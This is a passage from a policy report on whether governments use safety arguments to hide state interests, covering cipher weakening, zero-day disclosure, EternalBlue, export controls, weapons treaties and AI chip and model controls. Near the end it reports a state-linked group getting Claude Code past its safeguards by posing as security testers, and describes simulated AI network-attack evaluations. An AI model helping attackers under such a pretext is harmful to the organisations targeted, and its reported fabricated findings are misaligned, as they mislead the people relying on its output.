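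TETRA's design exempted some users from the weakened encryption. European police forces paid for a stronger cipher, TEA2, which only they, the armed forces and a few other users could have. Approved public safety agencies elsewhere could buy TEA3, and most other customers got TEA1. European governments therefore protected their own emergency services well, but left foreign police forces, and many pipelines and electricity grids at home, with TEA1, whose key a laptop could break. Murgatroyd said he knew of no attacks on TETRA, and Zetter replied that an intelligence agency would have been unlikely to tell him about one.

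He recommended that users who needed more security add a second layer of encryption. In August 2025 the Dutch researchers reported that one such product shortened its own key from 128 bits to 56. ETSI had also planned to keep its replacement ciphers secret, as governments had strongly recommended, but it published them in 2024.

### How the US government decides whether to disclose a flaw

An agency that finds a flaw in someone else's software can exploit it without weakening anything, as long as it keeps the flaw secret. Specialists call such a flaw a zero-day because the software's maker has had no days to repair it. The US government decides whether to disclose or withhold these flaws through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which "equities" means the competing interests of its agencies. The process's public charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States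 Government* (2017), gives priority to disclosure unless there is "a demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security.

1. An agency that learns of a new flaw which is not publicly known reports it to a secretariat, along with a recommendation to disclose or withhold it. The NSA runs the secretariat.
2. The secretariat tells the other agencies within one working day. They have five working days to say whether the flaw affects their work and whether they agree with the recommendation.
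3. If they disagree, they try to settle the matter among themselves and then take it to a review board. The board includes the CIA and the Defense Department, but also the departments of Commerce, Treasury, Energy and Homeland Security. It looks for consensus and votes if it can't reach one.
4. An agency that loses the vote can appeal to the staff of the National Security Council.
5. If the decision is to disclose, the government tells the software's maker, within seven working days where possible. If the decision is to withhold, the board looks at the flaw again every year.

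The board considers how widely people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, and how likely others are to find the flaw. It also asks what intelligence the agencies would gain from the flaw and whether they could get it another way.

Some flaws never reach the board. The charter lets agreements with foreign governments and private companies restrict what officials may disclose. An agency can also avoid the review by paying to use a tool without learning how it works. In 2016 the FBI paid a contractor to unlock the iPhone of a dead terrorist in San Bernardino, California, then said it could not submit the flaw for review because it had bought only the use of the tool and did not know how it worked.

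Senator Wyden released the government's first public count at the end of the Biden administration. The *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, says that the process led to the disclosure of 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year. Agencies had first submitted ten of these in earlier years, so the government must have kept those ten for some time before changing its mind. The office did not know how many of the 39 the makers had fixed. Zetter explains in *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* that the numbers of flaws agencies submitted for review or excluded from it go to Congress in a classified report. The public therefore cannot tell whether 39 is most of the flaws or a small fraction.

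### EternalBlue, WannaCry and NotPetya

EternalBlue was an NSA tool for breaking into computers through a flaw in how Windows shares files over a network. The *Washington Post* reported in May 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years. One former NSA employee compared it to "fishing with dynamite", and others called the intelligence it produced extraordinary. Some officials had discussed whether the flaw was dangerous enough to tell Microsoft about.

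The NSA did not warn Microsoft about the flaw behind EternalBlue, one of its hacking tools, until it had lost control of the tool. In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017 after the NSA's warning, and the group published EternalBlue a month later.

On 12 May 2017 the WannaCry worm used EternalBlue to spread between computers, encrypting files and demanding a ransom. It infected more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service trusts and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments. The British government later estimated that the attack cost the health service £92 million, and a firm that models risks for insurers estimated the worldwide loss at up to $4 billion. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea.

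NotPetya followed on 27 June. Russian military intelligence planted it in an update to Ukrainian tax software, and from there it spread through the networks of multinational companies and destroyed their data. The shipping company Maersk lost up to $300 million and the drug maker Merck about $870 million. The White House estimated the total damage at $10 billion.

The NSA was only partly to blame for this harm. Microsoft had released a patch two months before WannaCry, and many victims had not installed it. NotPetya also spread by stealing passwords, so it could reach even patched computers. But if the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw five years earlier, far more computers would have been patched, and the tool the Shadow Brokers published would have been much less valuable.

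The Shadow Brokers may not have been the first outsiders to get hold of the agency's methods. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese group had been using versions of related NSA tools since March 2016. Symantec thought the group might have copied them after observing an NSA attack, which would mean that each use of a secret tool gave its targets a chance to learn how it worked.

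### How often other people find the same flaw

NOBUS also fails if someone else finds the flaw independently. In 2017, two groups of researchers estimated how often this happens, and their estimates differed by a factor of about three.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, studied more than 200 flaws that a private group had found and learned to exploit between 2002 and 2016. They estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7 percent of such a collection within a year. A flaw typically remained secret for almost seven years. In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 4,300 flaws in two web browsers, the Android phone system and a popular encryption library. Using separate reports of the same flaw, they estimated that 15 to 20 percent are rediscovered within a year.

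The two studies looked at different kinds of flaws. The group whose flaws RAND studied sold or used what it found, so it had reason to look for flaws that others would miss. The flaws in *Taking Stock* came from popular programs that many people were searching at the same time, often with similar tools and in the hope of a reward. The studies also counted rediscoveries differently. RAND counted one only when someone made the flaw public, while *Taking Stock* counted duplicate reports to the software's maker, even if they arrived only a few days apart.

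The flaws RAND studied are probably more like those in the NSA's collection, so its figure is the better guide to how often researchers find and publish a flaw the agency already holds. But both figures may understate how often others find the same flaws, because neither study could count the cases most important to NOBUS, in which a foreign intelligence service finds the same flaw and also keeps it secret.

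If the annual rate of rediscovery stayed constant, someone else would find about a quarter of flaws within five years at RAND's rate, and more than half at the rate in *Taking Stock*. The NSA kept EternalBlue for more than five years. The belief behind NOBUS is likely to be right about any one flaw in a given year, but wrong about several flaws in a large collection.

The estimates also predate AI models that are good at finding flaws. The NSA now uses such models. If many people run similar models on the same code, they may find the same flaws more often. In 2014, as President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, Michael Daniel defended the government's process for deciding which flaws to withhold. In *After the Flood*, Daniel (2026) argues that the large number of AI-discovered flaws requires changes to that process.

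### The agencies' defence

Daniel argued in 2014 that disclosing a flaw can mean giving up intelligence that might stop a terrorist attack or expose a more dangerous weakness. Rob Joyce, who had led the NSA's hacking unit, made a similar case when he published the charter for the White House in 2017. Hostile governments would keep the flaws they knew about secret whatever the United States did. An intelligence service has to break into foreign computers, so a complete ban on withholding flaws would in practice ban much of its lawful work.

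Some critics of government back doors accept that police may exploit software flaws. *Lawful Hacking* (2014), by Steven Bellovin, Matt Blaze and colleagues, argued that police should use existing flaws instead of making companies build new ones. Investigators would have to choose their targets, and the public's devices would not be given an extra weakness. The paper also argued that police should report each flaw to the software's maker as soon as they found it, even while using it. Because repairs take time, investigators would usually still be able to use the flaw for a while.

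The agencies also say that they disclose most of the flaws they find. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed 91 percent of those that went through its internal review, and Joyce gave a similar figure for the government as a whole. These figures may be accurate, but they don't show when the flaws were disclosed, and Reuters reported that the NSA often used flaws before disclosing them. The figures also count all flaws equally, so an agency could disclose nine minor flaws, keep one as serious as EternalBlue, and truthfully report 90 percent. Schneier, in *More Detail on the Juniper Hack and the NSA PRNG Backdoor*, objected that many flaws are useless for attack, so the important number is how often the government discloses those it can exploit.

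### Export controls on private intrusion software

While the NSA was using EternalBlue, governments agreed to restrict companies that sold similar tools. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 countries that coordinate export controls on weapons and technologies with military uses. In December 2013 it added "intrusion software" to the controlled items, meaning software that evades a computer's defences to extract data or take control. Researchers had found that European companies such as Gamma and Hacking Team were selling spyware to governments that used it against journalists and dissidents.

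The rule covered the systems that create, deliver and operate intrusion software, and the technical knowledge for developing it. It did not cover the software itself, so a person with spyware on their phone could cross a border without a licence. The control on technical knowledge also affected researchers who report flaws. They usually have to show the software's maker how an attack would work, and under a strict reading that explanation was an export if the maker was abroad. In 2015 Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo, where researchers demonstrated flaws so that companies could repair them, because its lawyers could not be sure of complying.

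The US Commerce Department proposed a strict version of the rule in May 2015, received more than 200 comments, mostly hostile, and went back to the other members to renegotiate. In December 2017 the members exempted technical knowledge that people exchange to disclose a flaw or respond to an attack. The US version took effect in March 2022.

This was a genuine safety rule, but its main weakness was that each member decided which sales to allow. Italy gave Hacking Team a general export licence in 2015 and withdrew it only in 2016, after leaked emails revealed the company's customers. The rule also left governments free to build and buy the same tools. In 2012 the NSA had bought a year's subscription to a service from Vupen, a French company that sold ways to exploit flaws. An agency could keep a flaw for five years with only the consent of other agencies, yet researchers had to worry about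 licences when they sent a flaw to the company that could repair it.

### Britain's order to Apple

Since 2022 Apple has offered Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that encrypts a customer's online backups with keys that Apple doesn't hold. In January 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to these backups, according to the *Washington Post*. The order was a technical capability notice, which requires a company to be able to hand over data when investigators have a warrant. The law forbids the company to reveal that the notice exists. This one reportedly covered customers worldwide.

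Ministers defended such powers in general by pointing to terrorism and the sexual abuse of children, and investigators can lose important evidence when only the suspect has the key. But in October 2024 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, had advised lawyers at high risk of attack to turn the setting on. The advice disappeared from its website after the order became known.

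Apple stopped offering the setting in Britain in February 2025 instead of building a way in, and challenged the order before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The British government wanted to keep even the existence of the case secret, but the tribunal refused in April. In August Tulsi Gabbard, the American director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand, which she said would have exposed Americans' data. The United States had once asked foreigners to accept keys held in Washington, but it objected when an ally wanted access to Americans' data.

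The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that the Home Office had issued a new order in September covering only British users. The government would neither confirm nor deny the order. Apple said then that it still could not offer the setting to new users in Britain.

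## How often safety reasons concealed state interests

The British government has never admitted that its order to Apple exists, so outsiders can't compare its public reason with its private one. Better records exist for the older cases, which the table compares with three restrictions on weapons: American atomic secrecy and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which let five countries keep nuclear weapons; President Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons in 1969; and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, whose members agree to destroy their stocks.

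The verdicts are this report's own, not taken from a published count. A mixed motive counts as disclosed when an attentive citizen could have learned of the state's interest from official statements or rules at the time.

| Case | Public reason | Reason in internal papers or testimony | Who was exempt | What had changed when the limit ended | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DES key length, 1977 | 56 bits were enough | The NSA had pressed for 48 bits | Classified government data, which had other ciphers | A private group had broken DES | Mixed, undisclosed |
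| Limits on cryptography research, 1977–1984 | Loss of intelligence, risk to American codes | The same | The NSA's own mathematicians | Protests had ended the secrecy orders | Mixed, disclosed |
| Encryption exports, 1991–2000 | Crime, terrorism and, less often, intelligence | Delaying strong encryption abroad | The government, with licences for banks and American firms | Strong foreign products were on sale | Mixed, disclosed |
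| Key escrow, 1993–1998 | Police wiretaps | The same, with access for national security | Government departments, which held their own keys | Customers had refused it | Mixed, disclosed |
| GPS error, 1990–2000 | National security | Military advantage | The armed forces and approved users | The military could deny GPS in one region | Mixed, disclosed |
| Satellite images, from 1994 | National security and foreign policy | Few papers are public | The government, which could buy sharper images | Foreign companies sold similar images | Mixed, disclosed |
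| Dual_EC_DRBG, 2006–2014 | More assurance for users | Memos reportedly described a weakness the NSA had planted | Whoever held the private number | Leaked documents had exposed it | Pretext, probably |
| GEA-1 and TEA1, from the 1990s | Keys of 64 and 80 bits | The ciphers had to be weak enough to export | European police and armies, which had TEA2 | Researchers had broken both | Mixed, undisclosed |
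| Withheld software flaws | Intelligence against terrorists and hostile states | Most decisions are secret | The agencies that hold the flaws | Still in force | Mixed, disclosed |
| Atomic secrecy and the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Danger of nuclear war | The same, and loss of American influence | Five nuclear powers | Still in force | Mixed, disclosed |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | Uncontrollable effects | Doubtful military use, danger of cheap weapons | Nobody, apart from defensive research | Still in force | State also bound |
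| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Cruelty and danger to civilians | Nuclear powers had little need of them | Nobody, apart from small equal allowances | Still in force | State also bound |

On this coding, governments concealed an interest in three of the nine technology cases and acknowledged it in six. The three cases of concealment all involved technical designs. Exporters can't obey a licensing rule unless the government publishes it, and any surveyor could measure the error in GPS, but a flaw in a cipher is most useful to an intelligence agency when nobody else knows about it. DES is only a partial example of concealment, because its key length was public and only the bargaining over it was secret.

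Several verdicts could reasonably go the other way. The public has not seen the full memos about Dual_EC_DRBG. Someone who took the FBI's speeches, rather than the NSA's testimony to Congress, as the government's public reason for the export rules would reclassify those rules as "undisclosed". The process for withholding software flaws was mostly secret until 2014. The table omits the Wassenaar controls on intrusion software because none of the four verdicts fits a rule that was sincerely meant but left governments free to use the same tools.

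### Atomic secrecy and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Nobody seriously disputes that nuclear weapons are dangerous. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made nearly all information about building them secret, even from Britain, whose scientists had helped build the first ones. The secrecy gained the United States only a few years. The Soviet Union, with help from its spies, tested a bomb in 1949, and Britain tested one in 1952.

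The Non-Proliferation Treaty put unequal nuclear rights in writing. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covers the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Those five promised to negotiate towards disarmament, while every other member promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections of its civilian nuclear plants. India refused to join because it thought the bargain discriminatory.

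In private, American officials gave the same safety reason for opposing the spread of nuclear weapons as they did in public, but they also wanted to protect American influence. The Committee on Nuclear Proliferation's *Gilpatrick Committee Report* (1965), written for President Johnson soon after China's first test, said that the dangers affected all countries and that the United States should set an example through its own policies. The committee also warned that as more countries got the weapons, "our diplomatic and military influence would wane". It objected to new nuclear powers even if they were friendly, which is consistent with both motives, because a friendly country's weapons could start a war by accident and could also make that country less dependent on Washington.

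The public did not get to discuss this reasoning. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, national security adviser McGeorge Bundy told Johnson that the report would stay out of public debate for now because Secretary of State Dean Rusk had real doubts about its recommendations. The treaty still counts as disclosed because any government that signed it could see which countries would keep the weapons.

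The inequality in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was open, but it still did harm. The Ploughshares Fund, which campaigns against nuclear weapons, argues in *The Impact of Nuclear Posture on Non-Proliferation* that the treaty lost some of its force as countries concluded that the nuclear powers never meant to disarm. But nuclear weapons spread less than President Kennedy feared in 1963, when he thought 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Half a century later, only nine did. The treaty does not fully explain this, because American security guarantees also gave allies such as Germany and Japan less reason to build their own weapons.

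### The renunciation of biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 Nixon gave up biological weapons and ordered the army to get rid of its stocks. He said their effects might be uncontrollable and could include global epidemics. He did not wait for other countries to do the same, and the convention banning the weapons followed in 1972.

At least one of the people who pressed for this decision had been thinking about America's military lead. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, worked for the government's arms control agency in the summer of 1963 and visited Fort Detrick, the army's biological laboratory. His guide showed him a building where the army made anthrax spores and explained that they would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview he gave at 94, Meselson recalled realising that the United States should want strategic weapons to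 be "so expensive that nobody could afford them but us".

Meselson had made much the same argument at the time, which matters because people can misremember their motives after 60 years. In a March 1969 talk printed by MIT Press (1970), he said that the spread of biological weapons would greatly increase the threat to nuclear nations because the weapons were relatively cheap. He called chemical and biological weapons the worst imaginable strategic weapons for a country like the United States. He also said that these weapons could kill tens of millions of civilians, so he was not concerned only with American power.

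The government had earlier considered an arrangement more like the nuclear one. In April 1966 Fisher, the arms control agency's deputy director, sent other departments a secret paper on stopping the spread of chemical and biological weapons (*Memorandum From the Deputy Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*). Under its proposals, the United States would help no other country acquire these weapons and would tell the public very little about them, but it would keep exchanging information with Britain, Canada, Australia and France. It would also keep its policy of not using the lethal kinds first, but would generally avoid making that promise in a treaty. Eliminating all countries' weapons could wait until inspectors had a reliable way to check. Officials saw the same danger in 1966 and 1969 but made opposite choices about whether to bind themselves.

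By 1969 US officials thought they had little to lose by giving up biological weapons. The Office of the Historian's *Talking Points Prepared for the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, for a meeting that October, records that most departments agreed on keeping only defensive research, although the Joint Chiefs of Staff might want more. The notes describe the weapons' effectiveness and controllability as questionable, and add that the country could quickly resume production if it kept its researchers and production plant ready. The government eventually gave up the plant too, converting it, at Pine Bluff in Arkansas, into a centre for research on toxic substances.

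Nixon's public explanation may have hidden some of the danger of biological weapons in order to reduce that danger. *Biological warfare*, a book review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, finds it plausible that he wanted to persuade poorer countries that the weapons were not worth having, even though secret American trials had shown that they could kill on a large scale. The review does not offer a document that proves this motive.

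A government may restrict its own weapons partly to preserve an advantage. When the United States gave up biological weapons, it had thousands of nuclear weapons, which few other countries could afford. These would have given it less of an advantage if anyone could make anthrax. The American decision did not restrain the Soviet Union, which signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built a larger biological weapons programme than the one Nixon had ended.

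### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires members to declare their chemical weapons and destroy them while international inspectors watch. The United States finished destroying its declared stocks in July 2023. Each member may keep up to a tonne of the most dangerous chemicals for purposes such as medical research and testing protective equipment. Unlike the exemption in the nuclear treaty, this allowance is the same for every member.

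The United States did keep one exemption. A 1998 law lets the president refuse an international inspection that may threaten national security. The chemical industry had interests too, as it wanted to be seen opposing chemical weapons and wanted a treaty that would not harm its business. Meselson recalled that Monsanto and DuPont each lent an employee to the negotiations and helped work out how inspectors could check a chemical plant.

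Countries with strong armies had a selfish reason to support a ban on chemical weapons. Meselson pointed out in 1969 that masks, protective suits and decontamination equipment slow down a complicated army more than a simple one, and that even guerrillas could fire nerve gas from mortars. Nuclear weapons already deterred large attacks on the United States. A full ability to retaliate with chemical weapons would have cost at least $2 billion to $3 billion more, according to Kissinger's notes, and only the Joint Chiefs had favoured it.

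The bans on biological and chemical weapons are an imperfect standard for judging the NSA. The United States could give up those weapons because it had more powerful ones, but the NSA of the 1990s had no comparable replacement for the messages that strong encryption would hide. Its refusal to accept limits on itself shows that it valued interception, but not that its officials were less honest than those who gave up anthrax weapons.

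### Why a percentage would mislead

The nine cases in the table don't give a usable estimate of how often governments hide an interest behind safety. They include one pretext (11 percent) and three concealed motives (33 percent). One reason these figures are unreliable is that they depend on how the cases are divided. Encryption exports are counted as one case, but the 40-bit limit, Lotus Notes and the licences for banks could each have been listed and judged separately. The exclusive purchase of pictures of Afghanistan could also be separated from the other limits on satellite images, and many people would classify that case as undisclosed.

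The cases are also a skewed sample, because historians and journalists mostly write about restrictions that caused a quarrel or a leak. They rarely cover routine, uncontested licence refusals, and they can't cover undiscovered deceptions.

A hypothetical example shows how much uneven study of cases could distort the estimated share of pretexts. Suppose governments impose 100 restrictions, of which 10 are pretexts. If writers study half of the pretexts because scandals attract them, but only a tenth of the other restrictions, 5 of their 14 cases will be pretexts, or 36 percent. If secrecy hides all but one of the pretexts and writers study half of the other restrictions, 1 of their 46 cases will be a pretext, or 2 percent. The true share is 10 percent both times. Nobody knows which distortion is larger for cryptography and satellites, so nobody can correct for it.

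Governments release internal papers late and incomplete. The volume of Johnson's *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* that covers DES was top secret until the NSA released it in 2007, 30 years after the government adopted the cipher. The agency blacked out parts of the history, and Aid noted in *The National Security Agency during the Cold War* that the National Security Archive, a private research group, was appealing against the cuts. The National Security Archive (2001) published key documents on Nixon's decision on biological weapons 32 years after he made it. With similar delays, researchers may not be able to judge an intelligence programme from 2010 until the 2040s.

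Even complete records might not reveal a single motive, because several officials can shape one decision for different reasons. Nixon's 1969 announcement left unclear whether it covered toxins, which are poisons made by living things, though chemists can make some of them too. According to Meselson, the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep toxins however they were made. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird would have allowed only those made by chemists. The State Department wanted to give up all toxins because keeping any would look bad. Kissinger proposed allowing the chemists' versions, and Meselson guessed that he did so to avoid a fight with Laird.

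Nixon was given three options on paper and ticked the one for giving up everything. Meselson had sent Kissinger a memo with technical arguments about artillery shells and how toxins enter the skin, along with a passage on the president's authority and credibility built around a line from a *Washington Post* editorial writer. Kissinger later told him that this passage was all that had mattered to the president. If that is true, the scientists' and generals' reasons explain why the choice reached Nixon, but he made it out of concern for his reputation. A researcher who recorded a single motive for the United States would therefore leave out the motives of most of the people involved.

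### How much an exemption should change the estimate

Nobody can calculate a reliable overall rate, but a particular fact about a restriction can still raise or lower the suspicion that its safety reasons concealed state interests. Bayes's rule, a basic result in probability, gives the size of that change if one knows how often the fact accompanies restrictions with concealed interests and restrictions without them. The numbers that follow are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

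Suppose that 300 of 1,000 safety restrictions are pretexts and the other 700 are sincere, and that governments exempt themselves from 95 percent of the pretexts and 80 percent of the sincere restrictions. Then 285 pretexts and 560 sincere restrictions have a state exemption. A restriction with an exemption therefore has a 285 in 845 chance of being a pretext, or about 34 percent. This is only slightly higher than the 30 percent for all restrictions, because governments exempt themselves from sincere restrictions nearly as often as from pretexts, for example by letting police carry guns that are banned for everyone else.

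The lack of an exemption would be more informative. On the same numbers, 15 pretexts and 140 sincere restrictions have no exemption, so the chance that a restriction without one is a pretext falls to about 10 percent. But the lack of an exemption doesn't prove that a restriction is sincere. Nixon's decision to renounce biological weapons suggests that a government can bind itself and still be protecting a military lead.

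The timing of a restriction's removal can be stronger evidence. Suppose governments lift the limit only after finding another way to keep their advantage in 70 percent of pretexts and 20 percent of sincere restrictions. Of the original 1,000 restrictions, 210 pretexts and 140 sincere cases would fit this pattern, so observing it doubles the chance of a pretext from 30 to 60 percent. The government's exemption should not raise that chance again, because a government has an advantage to replace only if it was exempt.

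| Evidence, with invented frequencies | Share of pretexts | Share of sincere cases | Estimate, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state is exempt | 95% | 80% | 34% |
| The state is not exempt | 5% | 20% | 10% |
| The state lifted the limit only once it had a substitute | 70% | 20% | 60% |

Timing barely changes the estimate when foreign suppliers have started selling the technology, as they had before the encryption and satellite limits ended.

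The GPS error fits the pattern in the table's last line. Clinton (2000), in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, announced both the end of the error and the new ability to deny GPS by region. But it would be absurd to put the chance of a hidden motive at 60 percent here. The Pentagon had said for years that the error had a military purpose, and direct evidence about a particular case is a better guide than general frequencies.

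The example also leaves out mixed motives, the most common verdict among the historical cases. Suppose instead that of the 1,000 restrictions, 300 are pretexts, 400 have mixed motives and 300 are purely about safety. A government with mixed motives also wants to keep its advantage, so assume that it waits for a substitute 70 percent of the time, as an insincere one does. Then 210 pretexts, 280 mixed cases and 60 purely sincere ones show the pattern. Among these, the chance that the state's advantage mattered rises from 70 to 89 percent, while the chance of a pretext rises only from 30 to 38 percent. Timing can therefore be much stronger evidence that officials wanted the advantage than that they did not believe in the danger.

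### Bootleggers and Baptists

Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) is a well-known economic account of rules that serve two purposes. Some American towns made bars and liquor stores close on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they removed the legal competition one day a week. Regulators were content too, since the law was easy to administer.

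Yandle claimed that the most successful efforts of this kind need an overarching public concern, which lets politicians give something to a small group while appearing to serve everyone. According to the Cato Institute's *Revisiting Bootleggers and Baptists*, he later argued more generally that lasting social regulation needs support from two distinctly different groups, one with a moral argument and one with an economic interest. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle called his original version of the theory "perhaps novel but crude".

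In the encryption dispute, the FBI resembles the Baptists and the NSA the bootleggers. The FBI could have been as sincere as the Baptists were, so the rule could serve a second purpose without anyone lying. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a working paper by an economist who had served in several administrations, found that the winning moral arguments can vary greatly from one administration to another. In cryptography, the main public argument shifted from lost intelligence in Inman's day to crime in the 1990s.

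Yandle also explained that such rules may end when a change in technology makes them hurt the group they used to protect, or when the public learns that they cost more than they are worth. The relaxation of encryption export controls in 2000 fits both explanations, because better foreign products had made the controls costly to American companies and possibly harmful to the NSA itself.

Comparing the NSA to a bootlegger is unfair in an important way. Congress pays the NSA to intercept foreign communications, whereas a bootlegger has no duty to sell whisky and does it for his own profit. Best reports that in 1998 the Senate Intelligence Committee described signals intelligence as a significant factor in protecting citizens and soldiers from terrorism, drug trafficking and the spread of weapons of mass destruction. If that is right, the state's advantage helps protect people, and a government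 that limits encryption to help both its police and its spies may be doing two parts of its job.

A government can also decide against its own agencies. The Cipher Brief describes the decontrol of encryption as such a decision, in which the White House concluded that secure communications and a strong software industry justified some loss to the police and the intelligence services. A government acting only to protect its own advantages would have had no reason to accept that loss.

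This is a good defence of having both duties, but it holds only if someone can weigh them against each other. Congress could do so in 1997, at least in private, because the NSA told it what harm unrestricted exports would do. The defence is weaker when the harm falls on foreigners, who have no vote on the trade-off. It fails for Dual_EC_DRBG, because even NIST, which issued the standard, did not know how the NSA had chosen the constants.

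## Restricted access to AI models with cyber capabilities, 2022 to early June 2026

The first American controls on advanced AI applied to chips. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department began to require licences for selling China the most powerful processors for training AI models and the machines that make them. It said that China could use this technology to modernise its armed forces, develop weapons and monitor its own people. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had given a blunter reason in a speech, saying that the United States must "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips.

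Chips are easier to control than the encryption programs of the 1990s. Only a few companies can make the best chips, those companies depend on American technology, and nobody can distribute a chip over the internet. A trained AI model is more like the encryption program PGP, because it is a file that people can copy.

### The diffusion rule

That file contains the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model, and can often remove its safeguards. On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a rule on the "diffusion" of AI that covered both chips and weights. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) described the rule as building on a long series of chip controls.

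The rule applied to closed models, whose developers keep the weights secret, trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, according to BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). A developer with 10,000 processors, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second, would need nearly four months to do that many.

The rule sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen allies could import chips without a licence. Most other countries needed licences for large orders. The government would normally grant these licences until a country reached its quota, then refuse them. Countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, could expect a refusal. Companies based in the United States or an allied country could install controlled model weights anywhere outside the embargoed group.

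BIS warned that malicious users could use AI to make chemical or biological weapons, attack computer networks and carry out mass surveillance. In the same announcement, Sullivan said the country had a responsibility to "preserve and extend American AI leadership". Some of the conditions fit Sullivan's aim better than the warning. American companies with a general permit to build data centres abroad had to keep at least half of their controlled chips in the United States, and could put no more than 7 percent in any one country outside the allied group. These limits would do little to stop a terrorist from asking a model about chemical weapons, but they would keep most of those companies' capacity to train advanced models where Washington and its allies could control it.

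Open-weight models were exempt, and so were closed models weaker than the best open-weight model. The exemption fits poorly with the safety rationale, because open-weight models are the easiest for criminals to get. But regulators cannot use licences to recall files already on the internet, so a regulator sincerely concerned with safety might have written the same exemption.

The Trump administration withdrew the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with it. In BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), officials argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation, and they also announced tighter controls on chips. Officials first told enforcement staff to ignore the rule, with a formal notice and a replacement to follow, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's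 AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). The limit on weights therefore never took effect. The withdrawal reveals little about motive, since the new officials disagreed with the old ones mainly about how to stay ahead.

Even if the rule had been in force, it would not have covered foreigners' use of American models over the internet. These users receive a model's answers but not its weights, and an attacker may need only the answers.

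### Evidence that AI models can attack networks

In September 2025 Anthropic found that a group it linked to the Chinese state was using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into computer networks. It disclosed the campaign in November. The operators told the model they worked for security firms and were testing defences. They targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

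Claude's output also included passwords that didn't work and public information presented as important discoveries, so the operators had to check everything. Outsiders can't verify most of this account, because only Anthropic could see how the group used Claude. The company had some reason to play the episode down, because its safeguards had failed to stop the campaign at the start, but also to play it up, because it recommended AI for defence.

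Better evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. It built a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, and estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish one. The table shows how many of each model's ten attempts completed the attack.

| Model | Developer | Results published | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
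| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | April 2026 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | April 2026 | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Anthropic | May 2026 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | May 2026 | 3 |
| Kimi K3, an open-weight model | Moonshot AI, in China | July 2026 | 1 |

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* lists several ways the test was easier than a real attack. The model started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and actions that would have set off alarms carried no penalty. Ten attempts are also too few to separate the mid-range scores, since a model that succeeds 45 percent of the time could easily score three one time and six another. But in three of ten attempts, the newer version of Mythos Preview also completed a second simulated attack, which no model had finished before.

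AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks AI models could reliably complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The institute's estimate the previous November was eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, but AISI could not measure by how much because its longest tasks were too few and too easy for these models.

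Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British government estimate from March 2026 that a full attempt at a simulated attack on a company cost about £65 with the best public model, which got more than halfway through the attack. They add that the attacks tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. In a separate test, models had to write working attacks against a browser component. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious result in any of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models achieved it in an average of 20.

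These results suggest that the hazard is real, because attackers gain something from the models, especially against weakly defended networks. But they don't show that attackers gain more than defenders, who can run the same models on their own software first.

### The limited release of Mythos Preview

Anthropic tried to give defenders that chance. On 7 April 2026 it announced Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. This was a gated release, in which only users approved by the developer or a government get access.

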